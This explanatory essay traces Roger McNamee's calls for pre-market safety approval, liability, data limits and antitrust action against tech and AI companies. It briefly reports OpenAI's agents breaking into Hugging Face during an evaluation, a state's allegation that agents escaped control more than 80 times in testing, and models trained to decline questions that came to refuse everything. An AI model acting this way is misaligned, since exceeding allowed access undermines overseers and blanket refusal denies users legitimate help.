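# Roger McNamee's calls for strong regulation of AI

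## From Facebook investor to advocate of technology regulation, 2017 to 2022

Roger McNamee (born 1956) is an American technology investor who advised Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in the company's early years. Since 2017 he has campaigned for laws to restrain Facebook and companies like it. He wants companies to prove that a technology product is safe before they sell it, and to pay for the harm it does. He also wants limits on their use of personal data and stricter enforcement of antitrust law. Since 2023 he has made similar demands of the companies behind large language models, the AI systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. But he developed most of his programme between 2017 and 2021, with Facebook and Google in mind.

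Two of the demands correspond to established legal ideas. Pre-market approval requires a maker to show a regulator that a product is safe before selling it, as drug companies must do with new medicines. Product liability law makes a maker or seller pay for the harm a defective product causes.

### Adviser, investor and critic

McNamee became a technology analyst in 1982, and in 1991 the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins invited him to start a fund. He told Justin Hendrix in *Roger McNamee Reflects on the Movement to Hold Tech Accountable* (2021) that he was there when Larry Page and Sergey Brin arrived with the original idea for Google. He has called himself an early investor in Google, but his advisory role came later, at Facebook.

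By McNamee's account in *How to Fix Facebook Before It Fixes Us* (2018), he began advising Zuckerberg in 2006, when Zuckerberg was 22 and everyone around him wanted him to accept Yahoo's billion-dollar offer for his company. McNamee told him to refuse and helped him work out how. He advised Zuckerberg for three more years and helped recruit Sheryl Sandberg from Google as chief operating officer. In 2007 Zuckerberg offered him either a board seat or a chance to invest, and he chose to invest. The Loop's *Big tech's big defector* (2019) puts the investment at more than $200 million, two years before Facebook went public.

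McNamee dates his doubts about Facebook to early 2016, when he saw misogynistic memes about Hillary Clinton spreading from groups that supported her rival Bernie Sanders. He ran a Facebook page for his rock band and knew how posts gained an audience, and the memes looked organised and paid for. News then emerged that a consulting firm had harvested data on people interested in Black Lives Matter and sold it to police departments. After the Brexit referendum in June, he began to suspect that Facebook's algorithms favoured whichever campaign made people angrier.

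On 30 October 2016, nine days before the US election, McNamee sent Zuckerberg and Sandberg a draft article. The Loop quotes his argument that Facebook had the power to stop the harm it enabled but at the time lacked "an incentive to do so." Both replied the next day that he was misreading the news. They referred him to another executive, Dan Rose, who said that Facebook was not a media company and so was not responsible for what third parties did on it. McNamee shelved the article and kept arguing in private until February 2017.

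Most of this story comes from McNamee himself. He did still own Facebook shares when he went public with his criticism, so he was not promoting his investments. His claims about elections need more caution. Facebook said that Russian material had reached up to 126 million Americans on its main platform, and McNamee treated the disclosures of late 2017 as confirming nearly everything he had suspected. The disclosures showed that Russian accounts had used the platforms on a large scale, but not how many votes changed as a result.

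### Briefings in Washington and a first list of rules

In April 2017 McNamee met Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who was warning that technology companies built their products to be addictive. In July the two met two members of Congress in Washington. Harris's argument was about public health, but the members wanted to hear about Russian interference and the platforms' growing monopoly power. McNamee called this an eye-opener and resolved to explain how the platforms related to both issues. The concerns of his first audience in Congress therefore partly shaped the antitrust part of his programme, though he and Harris also joined the advisory board of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group.

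They returned in September with Renée DiResta, a researcher on how conspiracy theories spread, for three days of meetings, at which they gave briefings rather than testimony. As lawmakers prepared for hearings on Russian meddling, McNamee drew up a curriculum for them that he jokingly called "Internet Platforms 101", according to The New Yorker's *Big Tech's Big Defector*. Adam Schiff, then on the House Intelligence Committee, told the magazine that McNamee had been "ahead of the curve" in urging him to look beyond foreign manipulation to how platforms set Americans against each other.

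His first detailed list of rules appeared in January 2018, in the same essay that told the Facebook story. It had eight items:

- a ban on bots that impersonate humans, or at least labels, blocking tools and liability for the harm bots cause;
- a freeze on acquisitions by the platforms until they had repaired the damage done and shown that a purchase would not reduce competition;
- disclosure of who pays for political and issue advertising;
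- disclosure of how algorithms choose what users see, preferably with outside audits;
- a right for users to refuse new contract terms and stay with the old version of a service;
- a time limit on the commercial use of personal data, perhaps ninety days, perhaps a year;
- ownership by users of their data, including the right to take their network of friends to a competitor;
- a return to the older American approach to monopoly, which did not treat higher prices as the only harm.

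Proof of safety before release is missing, and the only liability is for bots.

McNamee's position on data privacy was fairly moderate at this stage. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies may use personal data, was about to take effect. In April 2018 he said in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Senators Brought Up Serious Issues With Facebook, McNamee Says* (2018) that it would be "a perfect outcome" if Facebook, Google and others embraced the GDPR. He doubted that Congress would pass anything similar soon.

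His book *Zucked* followed in February 2019. In an extract published by the University of Chicago's ProMarket blog, McNamee described damage to democracy, public health, privacy and competition, and identified two ways to reduce it. He considered the more effective way to be for users to force change by withdrawing their attention. The other was government intervention, which he said he would normally approach "with extreme reluctance".

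### The Ottawa hearings

Three months later, he asked governments to switch the platforms off. He made the request in Ottawa at parliamentary hearings of the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy, a group of legislators from a dozen countries, hosted by a committee of Canada's House of Commons. The US Congress did not have a delegation there.

On the evening of 27 May 2019, McNamee and the other witnesses made short statements to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics and took no questions. McNamee said that the industry could not govern itself and that its business models by nature invaded privacy and undermined democracy. *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2019) records his view that the only remedy with a chance of success was to shut down the platforms, as Sri Lanka had recently done after a terrorist attack.

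He gave his full testimony the next morning, alongside Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School whose work supplied much of his theory. Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for a business model that collects data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it for profit. She told the committee that companies competing in this way first need a lot of data, then many kinds of it, and eventually intervene in behaviour, because people are easiest to predict when someone is steering them. McNamee put the same idea more vividly, saying that Google and Facebook build a "data voodoo doll" of every consumer and use it to control the choices that person sees.

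His proposals are in the transcript for 28 May, also titled *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2019). At a minimum, he said, governments should ban four practices:

- web tracking, which follows people from site to site;
- the scanning of email and documents;
- third-party data commerce, the buying and selling of personal data by companies other than the one to which the person gave it;
- ambient surveillance, by products such as Amazon's Alexa.

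McNamee's second option was a tax to make micro-targeted advertising unprofitable. He ranked it lower because the platforms were already moving into transport and financial services, so a victory over their advertising might achieve little. Antitrust law would make room for companies with other business models. But he said the most effective path was to shut the platforms down "at least temporarily", and that any country could go first.

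During questions, Edwin Tong, a member of Singapore's parliament, liked the Sri Lankan example because he wanted governments to be able to stop online falsehoods quickly. McNamee answered that he would not ordinarily favour so much intervention but saw no alternative, since the power to shut the platforms down was the only leverage governments had. He wanted to use it to end the business model. When the Estonian delegate asked for three steps other than shutdown, McNamee did not name three. He returned to the threat of shutdown and compared the platforms to the chemical companies of the 1950s, which poured mercury and chromium into fresh water and earned high margins until society made them responsible for the damage.

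In the same answer, McNamee said that about 70% of North America's AI professionals worked at Google, Facebook, Microsoft or Amazon, and that "to a first approximation" all of them were working on behavioural manipulation. He offered no evidence for the second claim, which is hard to believe because these companies also worked on translation and cloud software. He objected only to the use of AI for manipulation, and said the technology had at least a million great applications.

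Nobody on the panel defended the platforms' business model, but several people in the room were uneasy about shutdowns. Jens Zimmermann, of the German Bundestag, said that many users feared a shutdown and that voters might see it as censorship. Zuboff agreed that authoritarian governments "would love Roger's recommendation", though she did not think that was its purpose. Maria Ressa, head of the Philippine news site Rappler, raised the most telling doubts, because she had more reason than anyone there to want the platforms gone. She had posted bail eight times in about three months, and at one point was receiving 90 hate messages an hour, but she opposed a shutdown because her company and others still used the platforms to organise. McNamee answered such worries by saying that people would give up nothing they loved, since the services had existed before the business model and would exist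 after it. That may be true in the long run, but it does little to help a journalist who needs to reach readers during a shutdown.

### Safety, privacy and competition

On 29 July 2020, McNamee set out a full programme of regulation in a TIME article, *Big Tech Needs to Be Regulated*. That day, a House antitrust panel questioned the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, as the Bennett School's *Tech Titans at Bay?* (2020) describes. The article's four headings were safety, privacy, competition and honesty. Under honesty, he called for an investigation under securities law into whether Google and Facebook overstated their advertising figures.

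McNamee added safety to his demands and put it first. He argued that new technologies should have to demonstrate safety, efficacy and freedom from bias before coming to market, as medicines do, and cited failures in facial recognition and AI. He wanted companies to pay for the harm they cause, as chemical companies do, and executives and engineers to be personally liable. He also wanted to narrow Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Platforms would keep this protection for posts shown in reverse chronological order but lose it for amplifying posts with algorithms.

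By August 2021, McNamee no longer treated honesty as a separate heading. In his conversation with Hendrix, he organised his case around safety, privacy and antitrust. He started the safety part with AI, saying that software trained on biased data perpetuates the bias in predictive policing, résumé screening and mortgage lending. He recalled that the House members he had worked with divided along the same three lines. He did not say that he took his headings from them, but the close match suggests that years of lobbying had some influence on how he organised his case. He also admitted that he had been too optimistic about Congress.

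In early October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified to the Senate. She had already given the *Wall Street Journal* internal documents about harm the company knew it was causing, which the newspaper used for a series of articles. McNamee responded on 7 October with *Facebook Will Not Fix Itself*, again in TIME. The article called for "something like an FDA for technology products", after the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines. The new agency would set safety standards, require annual audits and certification, and impose huge financial penalties for harm. McNamee had compared technology with medicines more than a year before Haugen's disclosures, but the proposal for an enforcement agency was new. Margaret Sullivan of The Washington Post also argued for a new regulator, in *If Facebook won't rein itself in, government must*, because she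 thought the existing ones moved too slowly.

| Demand | January 2018 | May 2019 | July 2020 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before sale | No | No | Yes, as for medicines | Yes, with a regulator |
| Paying for harm | For bots only | In principle, as for chemicals | Companies, executives and engineers | Huge financial penalties |
| Personal data | Time limit; user ownership | Four bans | Opt-in consent | Ban on surveillance capitalism, or at least on third-party use of sensitive data |
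| Antitrust | Freeze on acquisitions; older approach to monopoly | Room for other business models | No company both runs a marketplace and sells in it; break-ups last | Updated laws |
| Tax on targeted advertising | No | Second option | No | No |
| Temporary shutdown | No | Yes | No | No |
| Securities investigation | No | No | Yes | No |

Antitrust was the only one of McNamee's demands that hardly changed, and his position on data shifted each time he set it out. In 2020 he criticised GDPR, which he had praised two years earlier, for leaving people to opt out of data use by companies they had never heard of. He proposed that every holder of personal data should need permission before each use or transfer, and called this perhaps the most practical path. He also turned against the idea that platforms should pay people for their data, arguing that the companies would set a low price and carry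 on as before. By October 2021 he preferred to ban surveillance capitalism outright, as Congress had banned child labour in 1938. His fallback was a ban on third-party use of sensitive data, such as health, location and financial records.

He gave no reason in either TIME article for dropping the shutdown. He still saw a need for leverage, but now looked for it in the courts. He told Hendrix that a felony indictment of executives might provide it, and pointed to a lawsuit in which Texas and other states accused Google and Facebook of fixing advertising prices. He had also become more aware of how much people relied on the platforms. In October 2021 he cited a six-hour outage of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp as proof of "absolute dependence on a service", and wrote that countless families, small businesses and patients depended on Facebook. In Ottawa he had promised that responsible companies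 would "emerge overnight" to replace the platforms, but in November 2022, with Twitter in turmoil under Elon Musk, he published an article that TIME's *Roger McNamee* page lists as "Twitter Is Collapsing, and Nothing Can Replace It".

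## Proof of safety before release and liability for harm

After ChatGPT brought large language models to a mass market, McNamee applied his earlier proposal for platforms to them. In *There Is Only One Question That Matters with AI* (2023), he argued that companies should not be free to release products "to the masses before demonstrating that those products are safe". At the time, people in the industry were arguing over a petition for a six-month moratorium on large AI experiments. Nearly 3,000 people had signed the petition, which came from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. McNamee wrote that a moratorium without a clear path to better development practices "accomplishes nothing", because companies had long treated self-regulation as permission to do as they pleased.

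He gave more detail that May, in a video call with the journalist Jonathan Alter and others that became Old Goats' *Regulate Tech*. He said technology should meet the same standard as drugs, aircraft and cars, and an agency "a level above the FDA" should allow products on the market only if they had been shown to be safe. The agency would also judge products already on sale, and he believed every consumer technology product among them would need major changes to stay on the market.

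Alter's text does not mark who is speaking. One speaker argues that Franklin Roosevelt's advisers regulated Wall Street without knowing much about it, and that a hasty rule for technology is easy to correct in a second version. The speaker is probably Alter, who has written about Roosevelt's first hundred days. McNamee said he agreed with how Alter framed the problem, but that does not mean he agrees that regulators' mistakes are easy to correct.

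US regulators treat McNamee's three model industries differently. The FDA reviews trial results for each new drug, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies each aircraft design. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator acts mostly afterwards, through spot checks and recalls. McNamee wants something above the FDA, which suggests that he has the drug model in mind. But in another passage, apparently also his, the test is only whether a company took "appropriate steps" to eliminate bias and harm. That test is much easier to pass, since a careful company can still make a dangerous product.

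### The Facebook emotion experiment

McNamee's main precedent in the TIME article is a 2012 experiment in which, he wrote, Facebook "made 155,000 people sad" without their knowledge or permission. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, soon published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about whether users had properly consented.

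For one week in January 2012, Kramer and colleagues altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week, so McNamee's figure is the size of one group, not a count of people who became sad. Among those who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Users wrote an average of about 200 words, so the drop in positive words was roughly one word for every five people. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The largest effect in the study was 0.02 standard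 deviations.

"Made 155,000 people sad" is therefore not a fair description, even given the researchers' point that tiny effects add up across a network of Facebook's size. McNamee's criticism about permission is better supported. Facebook relied on the data policy that users accept when opening an account, and Cornell University's ethics board decided that the study fell outside its rules because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Researchers and journalists objected to the lack of real consent and outside ethical review, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*.

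The experiment is an awkward precedent for testing before release, though. It was the kind of controlled trial a regulator might demand, but it was wrong because the people in it had not agreed to take part. It also suggests how large such trials might have to be. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations requires about 40,000 people in each group.

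### Testing a product with no fixed use

A drug company tests a medicine for a particular disease at a particular dose, but people use a chatbot for almost anything. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026), a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued against relying on pre-release approval because a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that did not exist when it certified the system. He would keep testing before release as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of systems in use, with protection for companies that report incidents and fix problems quickly.

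Stoica has a financial interest in the outcome because he co-founded the AI and data companies Databricks and Anyscale. His comparison with human beings also supports his argument less than he suggests. Society does not imprison everyone who is capable of a crime, but it does require drivers and doctors, both of whom he mentions, to qualify before they drive or practice.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter rules for the industry, studied the drug comparison in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute concluded that FDA-style review suits particular applications best. For the general models underneath, it thought listing the potential harms in advance might be impossible. It also found no agreement on how to measure the benefits of AI. The FDA weighs benefits against risks, and a regulator that looked only at risks would have no basis for approving anything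 that ever does harm.

Even so, the researchers considered pre-market approval potentially the most powerful point at which to intervene, and their reasons support McNamee's rule better than any argument he has made himself. A company that cannot sell without approval has a strong incentive to produce evidence, whereas the FDA's power falls sharply once a drug is on sale. They also pointed out that much of what is now known about how drugs work is known because companies had to supply it.

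McNamee has part of an answer to these critics. His 2020 programme required proof of efficacy as well as safety, and he told Alter's group that regulators could judge a product by its consequences without knowing how it worked. That helps with systems nobody fully understands, but regulators would still have to decide which consequences to test for before anyone has used the product. He does not appear to have addressed this problem. His rule would be more workable if the agency approved specific uses, such as medical advice or companionship for children, and required developers to document the underlying models.

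AI products also change after sale. For this reason, Sharkey (2024), a law professor at New York University, would shift the emphasis from approval to monitoring and lawsuits in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*. She notes that even drug trials leave much unknown, because eventual patients are more numerous and varied than the people in the trials. The FDA at first accepted only AI medical devices whose algorithms stayed fixed in use, and has had to rethink its approach for those that keep learning. In Sharkey's view, lawsuits reveal hidden risks and so give regulators the information they need to write good rules.

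Approval can also block liability claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court decided that full FDA approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most product liability claims under state law, as The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains. If Congress copied that system for AI, an approved chatbot might get the same protection, and McNamee's demand for proof of safety would then undermine his demand for liability. Sharkey proposes letting a claim proceed when the plaintiff presents evidence of a risk that the agency did not consider. McNamee would need a similar provision but has not proposed one.

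### Innovation and competition with China

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants much lighter regulation. At the May 2025 House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing recorded in *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), he argued that Congress gave internet entrepreneurs a free hand in the 1990s, and that by 2022 the digital economy accounted for more than $4 trillion of output and 8.9 million jobs. He said existing laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and consumer protection already cover harm from AI. He asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI regulation because small companies would struggle with hundreds of conflicting rules.

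McNamee answers the innovation argument by saying that engineers always work within constraints. He told Alter's group that if the government told technology companies not to hurt people, they would quickly adapt and make very good products. That is plausible for Google or OpenAI, but less so for a start-up that cannot afford large trials. AI Now's researchers, who are critical of the industry, describe the FDA as a clear example of regulation that hinders competition. McNamee also wants to open the market to newcomers, so hindering competition would work against his own programme.

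In response to concerns about competition with China, McNamee asked in TIME how "bad answers, disinformation, and civil rights violations" would help the United States compete, and said that America wins with products such as jet aircraft, soft drinks and entertainment. Aircraft are a good example for him because American manufacturers became world leaders while needing government approval for each design. But his reply assumes that AI products are mostly bad, and it becomes less convincing as they become more useful.

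At the same hearing, Amba Kak of AI Now objected that relying on existing law would leave people with slow, costly and complicated litigation, and that some harms have no remedy. She cited Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. Thierer had a point about existing law, which state attorneys general have since used against OpenAI. But a lawsuit can at best compensate a family after a death, so McNamee has the better case for acting earlier on harm of that kind.

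### Accusations of negligence

In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (October 2026), McNamee argued that the industry had talked about human extinction partly to avoid accountability for the damage its products do. He wrote that recent hacks, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, violated anti-hacking laws and could be felonies. At a minimum, he thought, the companies had been negligent. He also thought the products did not seem to meet consumer safety standards, citing ChatGPT's role in a school shooting in British Columbia and the role of several chatbots in suicides.

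Some of these accusations would be easier to prove than others. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires a knowing or intentional break-in, and a company that lost control of its agents can say it did not intend one. Negligence is the more promising charge because it does not require intent. McNamee did not name a consumer safety standard that chatbots fail.

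McNamee has given few details of how liability would work. He did not say whether a victim should have to prove carelessness, or who should pay when one company builds a model and another sells the product. His most detailed ideas still appear to date from 2020, and his proposal about posts that platforms amplify does little for victims of chatbots, which generate their own text. Sharkey notes that product liability typically deals with physical injuries, so it would also offer little help with the damage to democracy that McNamee has complained of since 2017.

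### What a suicide case would require

In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California state court over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, which appears to cover the same case, reports that the daughter confided in ChatGPT the night she died and that her mother blames the chatbot's design.

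Under McNamee's rule, OpenAI would have had to show that ChatGPT was safe before releasing it. He has not said what evidence would be enough. If the agency followed the drug model, the company would have to test the chatbot on the people most at risk, including teenagers and users in crisis, and repeat the tests for each major new version. The tests could hardly measure deaths directly, because about 14 Americans in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, and a trial able to detect a 10% increase would need nearly 12 million people in each group for a year. The agency would have to accept a substitute, such as how often the chatbot encourages self-harm in simulated conversations, and judge how well it predicts what happens to real people over months of use. The agency would also need to consider the people the chatbot helps.

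To win a negligence claim, the mother must prove that OpenAI owed her daughter a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the death by that failure. OpenAI has contested duty in another case, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker when users tell the chatbot that they want to die.

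Under product liability, the mother would have to show that ChatGPT counts as a product, that it had a defective design or inadequate warnings, and that the defect caused the death. She would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The litigation over Setzer's death gives her some support for treating this kind of software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the design of the Character.AI app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

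Courts judge a design either by what ordinary consumers expect or by weighing its risks against its benefits, sometimes in comparison with a reasonable alternative. A safer alternative might be a chatbot that ends conversations about methods of suicide. The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is the closest existing law comes to McNamee's rule, but it applies only after someone has been harmed.

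Causation will probably be the hardest thing to prove under either theory, because a suicide usually has several causes. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have combined many of the ChatGPT harm suits into one proceeding, No. 5431. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the claimants, announced new negligence suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. By early December, none of the suicide cases against OpenAI appeared to have a ruling or trial date.

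### State lawsuits and federal bills

State governments have mostly accused OpenAI of deception. Florida sued first, in June 2026, claiming that the company had released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found that their main charge was that OpenAI had made unfounded safety claims. A company that promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue for deception, but McNamee's rule would still apply to it.

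California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and alleged that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state wants damages and a court order to stop such activities. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

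Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, much as McNamee does, and said that companies must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". His statement covers testing, while McNamee's rule takes effect when a company wants to sell a product. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so a company could follow McNamee's rule fully and still lose control of a model it had not released. The rule might even increase that risk, because it would require more testing.

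The bill in Congress closest to McNamee's demand for liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings, but it would not require approval before release.

Three newer proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by early December. The MONITOR Act is closest to McNamee's position because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had praised McNamee's early warnings about platforms. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety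 standards.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, who might catch problems in testing that McNamee's rule would miss. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

All three proposals target the most advanced models. McNamee's broader rule would cover any technology product that reaches consumers, including a companion app for teenagers that runs on an older model.

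## Limits on data and action against dominant firms

McNamee's remaining demands concern the personal data that technology companies collect and the market power of the largest ones. In the 2023 call that Old Goats published, he put his data rule most plainly, saying that companies may not manipulate people or trade their most intimate data with third parties, and may "only use data to deliver a specific service that they have requested". In mid-2025 he told the podcast host Gil Duran, in *AI Empire and Tech's Quest for Power*, that regulation "has to start with privacy". He sits on the board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy laws.

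The rule is stricter than his 2020 proposal, which would have let companies use data in any way a person agreed to. His 2021 argument in Aventine's *How Business Models Have Shaped Big Tech* suggests why consent is not enough. He said that Facebook had helped radicalise the rioters who attacked police at the US Capitol that January, and that it made no difference to the officers whether they used Facebook. Withholding their own data would not have protected them.

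### From training data to a personalised chatbot

McNamee has not spelled out what the rule would mean for an AI developer, but most of it follows from his wording. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that training data comes from the web, social media and data brokers. Someone who posts about an illness on a patients' forum has asked the forum to show the post to other patients, but has not asked anyone to train a model on it. On a strict reading, the developer would have to remove personal information from the pages it scrapes and could not buy health or location records from a broker. Novels and physics textbooks would mostly fall outside the rule, because they contain little personal data.

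A developer may also want to train on its own customers' emails, documents or conversations. McNamee told Duran that users of Microsoft Office 365 and Google Apps must assume that the companies process everything users type for AI, and that some prompt could make a model reproduce a firm's secrets in full. Models do memorise parts of their training data, but he gave no evidence that this happens with office documents, and Microsoft says it does not train its general models on business customers' files. His rule would make such a promise compulsory and extend it to consumers.

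The rule's effect on product improvement is less clear. A spam filter, for example, works because it learns from everyone's mail. If improving a product counts as part of the service, a developer could describe almost any training as improvement. Otherwise, the rule would forbid some uses of data that most people welcome.

Once the chatbot is on sale, the developer could use whatever a customer types to answer her, and could remember that she is a vegetarian if she wants it to. But it could not add her shopping history from another company, or use what she has said about being lonely to sell her things or keep her talking. A maker of companion apps would reply that companionship is the service she requested, so much depends on what counts as manipulation, which McNamee has not defined. Kurt Andersen, who interviewed him for Aventine, mentioned an idea from *Zucked* that would help. Companies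 with intimate data would be fiduciaries, obliged to act in a person's best interests as a lawyer must, which is a test courts already know how to apply.

The GDPR also limits the use of data to stated purposes, but it lets companies claim a "legitimate interest" in using data without consent. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users in Europe. McNamee's rule would presumably forbid that training. The United States has no general privacy law, and Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, still lists one among the priorities for Congress.

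Congress has dealt with one of McNamee's complaints. In the 2023 call he apparently said that China could buy 15,000 to 20,000 data points on every American for about $100,000, and that nothing stopped brokers from selling them. A 2024 law bars brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries, but they may still sell it to American AI developers.

### Expert data and the causes of error

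McNamee also wants developers to train their models on "highly valid data", even though it would cost them much more. This demand is separate from the privacy rule, because a conspiracy website can be full of falsehoods without containing anyone's personal data. In his 2023 TIME article, McNamee argued that AI "can only be as good as the content used to train it". He wrote that engineers could use material written by experts, but few do because scraping the web is free. The resulting systems are right some of the time, but users cannot tell when without doing the research themselves.

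*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the question, but their main argument is mathematical. They prove that a model will usually make errors even if its training data contains none.

The proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting valid statements from errors in a mixture that is half of each. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, less two corrections that are usually small. Where the data contain a pattern, as with spelling, a model sorts well and so writes well. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess among 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong.

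The share of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how often a model will get such facts wrong. If many birthdays appear just once, many others probably do not appear at all. When 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the authors expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Removing false birthdays from the data would not help. Using a smaller collection of expert writing might even make the problem worse, since it would probably repeat obscure facts less often than the web does.

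Some mistakes have little to do with facts. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials, it answered two or three.

A model can still avoid many errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think models rarely do so because most of the tests developers use give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer lost three points, answering would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 75% sure.

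This remedy can make a model less useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that a model can't eliminate false answers without also declining some questions it would have answered correctly. *KARL* (2026) describes models that were rewarded for declining and learned to do it so often that their accuracy fell, with some refusing every question.

Better data would still help, because Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the training data contain falsehoods, as real data always do. But a rule requiring "valid" data would not prevent the bias McNamee warned about in 2021, because a bank's lending records can be accurate and still reflect past discrimination.

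By October 2026 McNamee explained errors differently, writing that language models are "inherently probabilistic" and calling their error rate unfixable. This fits the mathematics better than his earlier claim about content, but "unfixable" goes too far, since a model can avoid an error by declining to answer. The word also weakens his case for making developers pay for expert data, because if errors are unfixable, better data won't fix them.

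### Copyright

McNamee's complaint about copyright has broadened. In 2023 he wrote that developers scraped the web "sometimes in violation of copyright law". By 2026 he was saying that the entire AI project had depended on theft of copyrighted material and private data, and he worried that government secrets could also end up in training data.

In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. He also held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

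Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors had brought too little evidence that AI-written books would damage the market for their own. He thought, however, that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. In February 2025, a third judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Ross appealed, and the Third Circuit heard the case that December. In April 2025, another judge allowed the main claims in *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft to go ahead. As of early 2026, no appeals court had decided whether AI training is fair use.

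It is therefore reasonable to call the pirated libraries "theft", but doubtful that the word fits training on books a company has bought. Even if the authors won completely, McNamee would not get the training data he wants, because copyright protects bad books as well as good ones, and a developer that pays for both can train on both.

### The case for antitrust

McNamee argues that better products exist or could exist but cannot reach the market. He made this argument about Facebook in *The Facebook Antitrust Case Is a Vital First Step* (McNamee, 2020), two days after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 48 states and territories sued the company. A social network becomes more valuable as more people join it, and he wrote that Facebook had grown so large that "no competitor can threaten it". It had bought the start-ups that might have threatened it, including Instagram and WhatsApp. He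 supported the attempt to undo both purchases.

McNamee's favourite precedent is the 1956 consent decree, a settlement between the Justice Department and AT&T, which then had a monopoly on American telephones. In the Aventine interview, he says the decree kept AT&T out of the new computer industry and made it license the transistor and other Bell Labs inventions to anyone, free of charge. He credits it with creating Silicon Valley. He also cites the *Carterfone* decision, which let other companies' equipment onto AT&T's network, and the break-up of AT&T in the 1980s. He concludes that antitrust set off every major cycle in technology since 1956.

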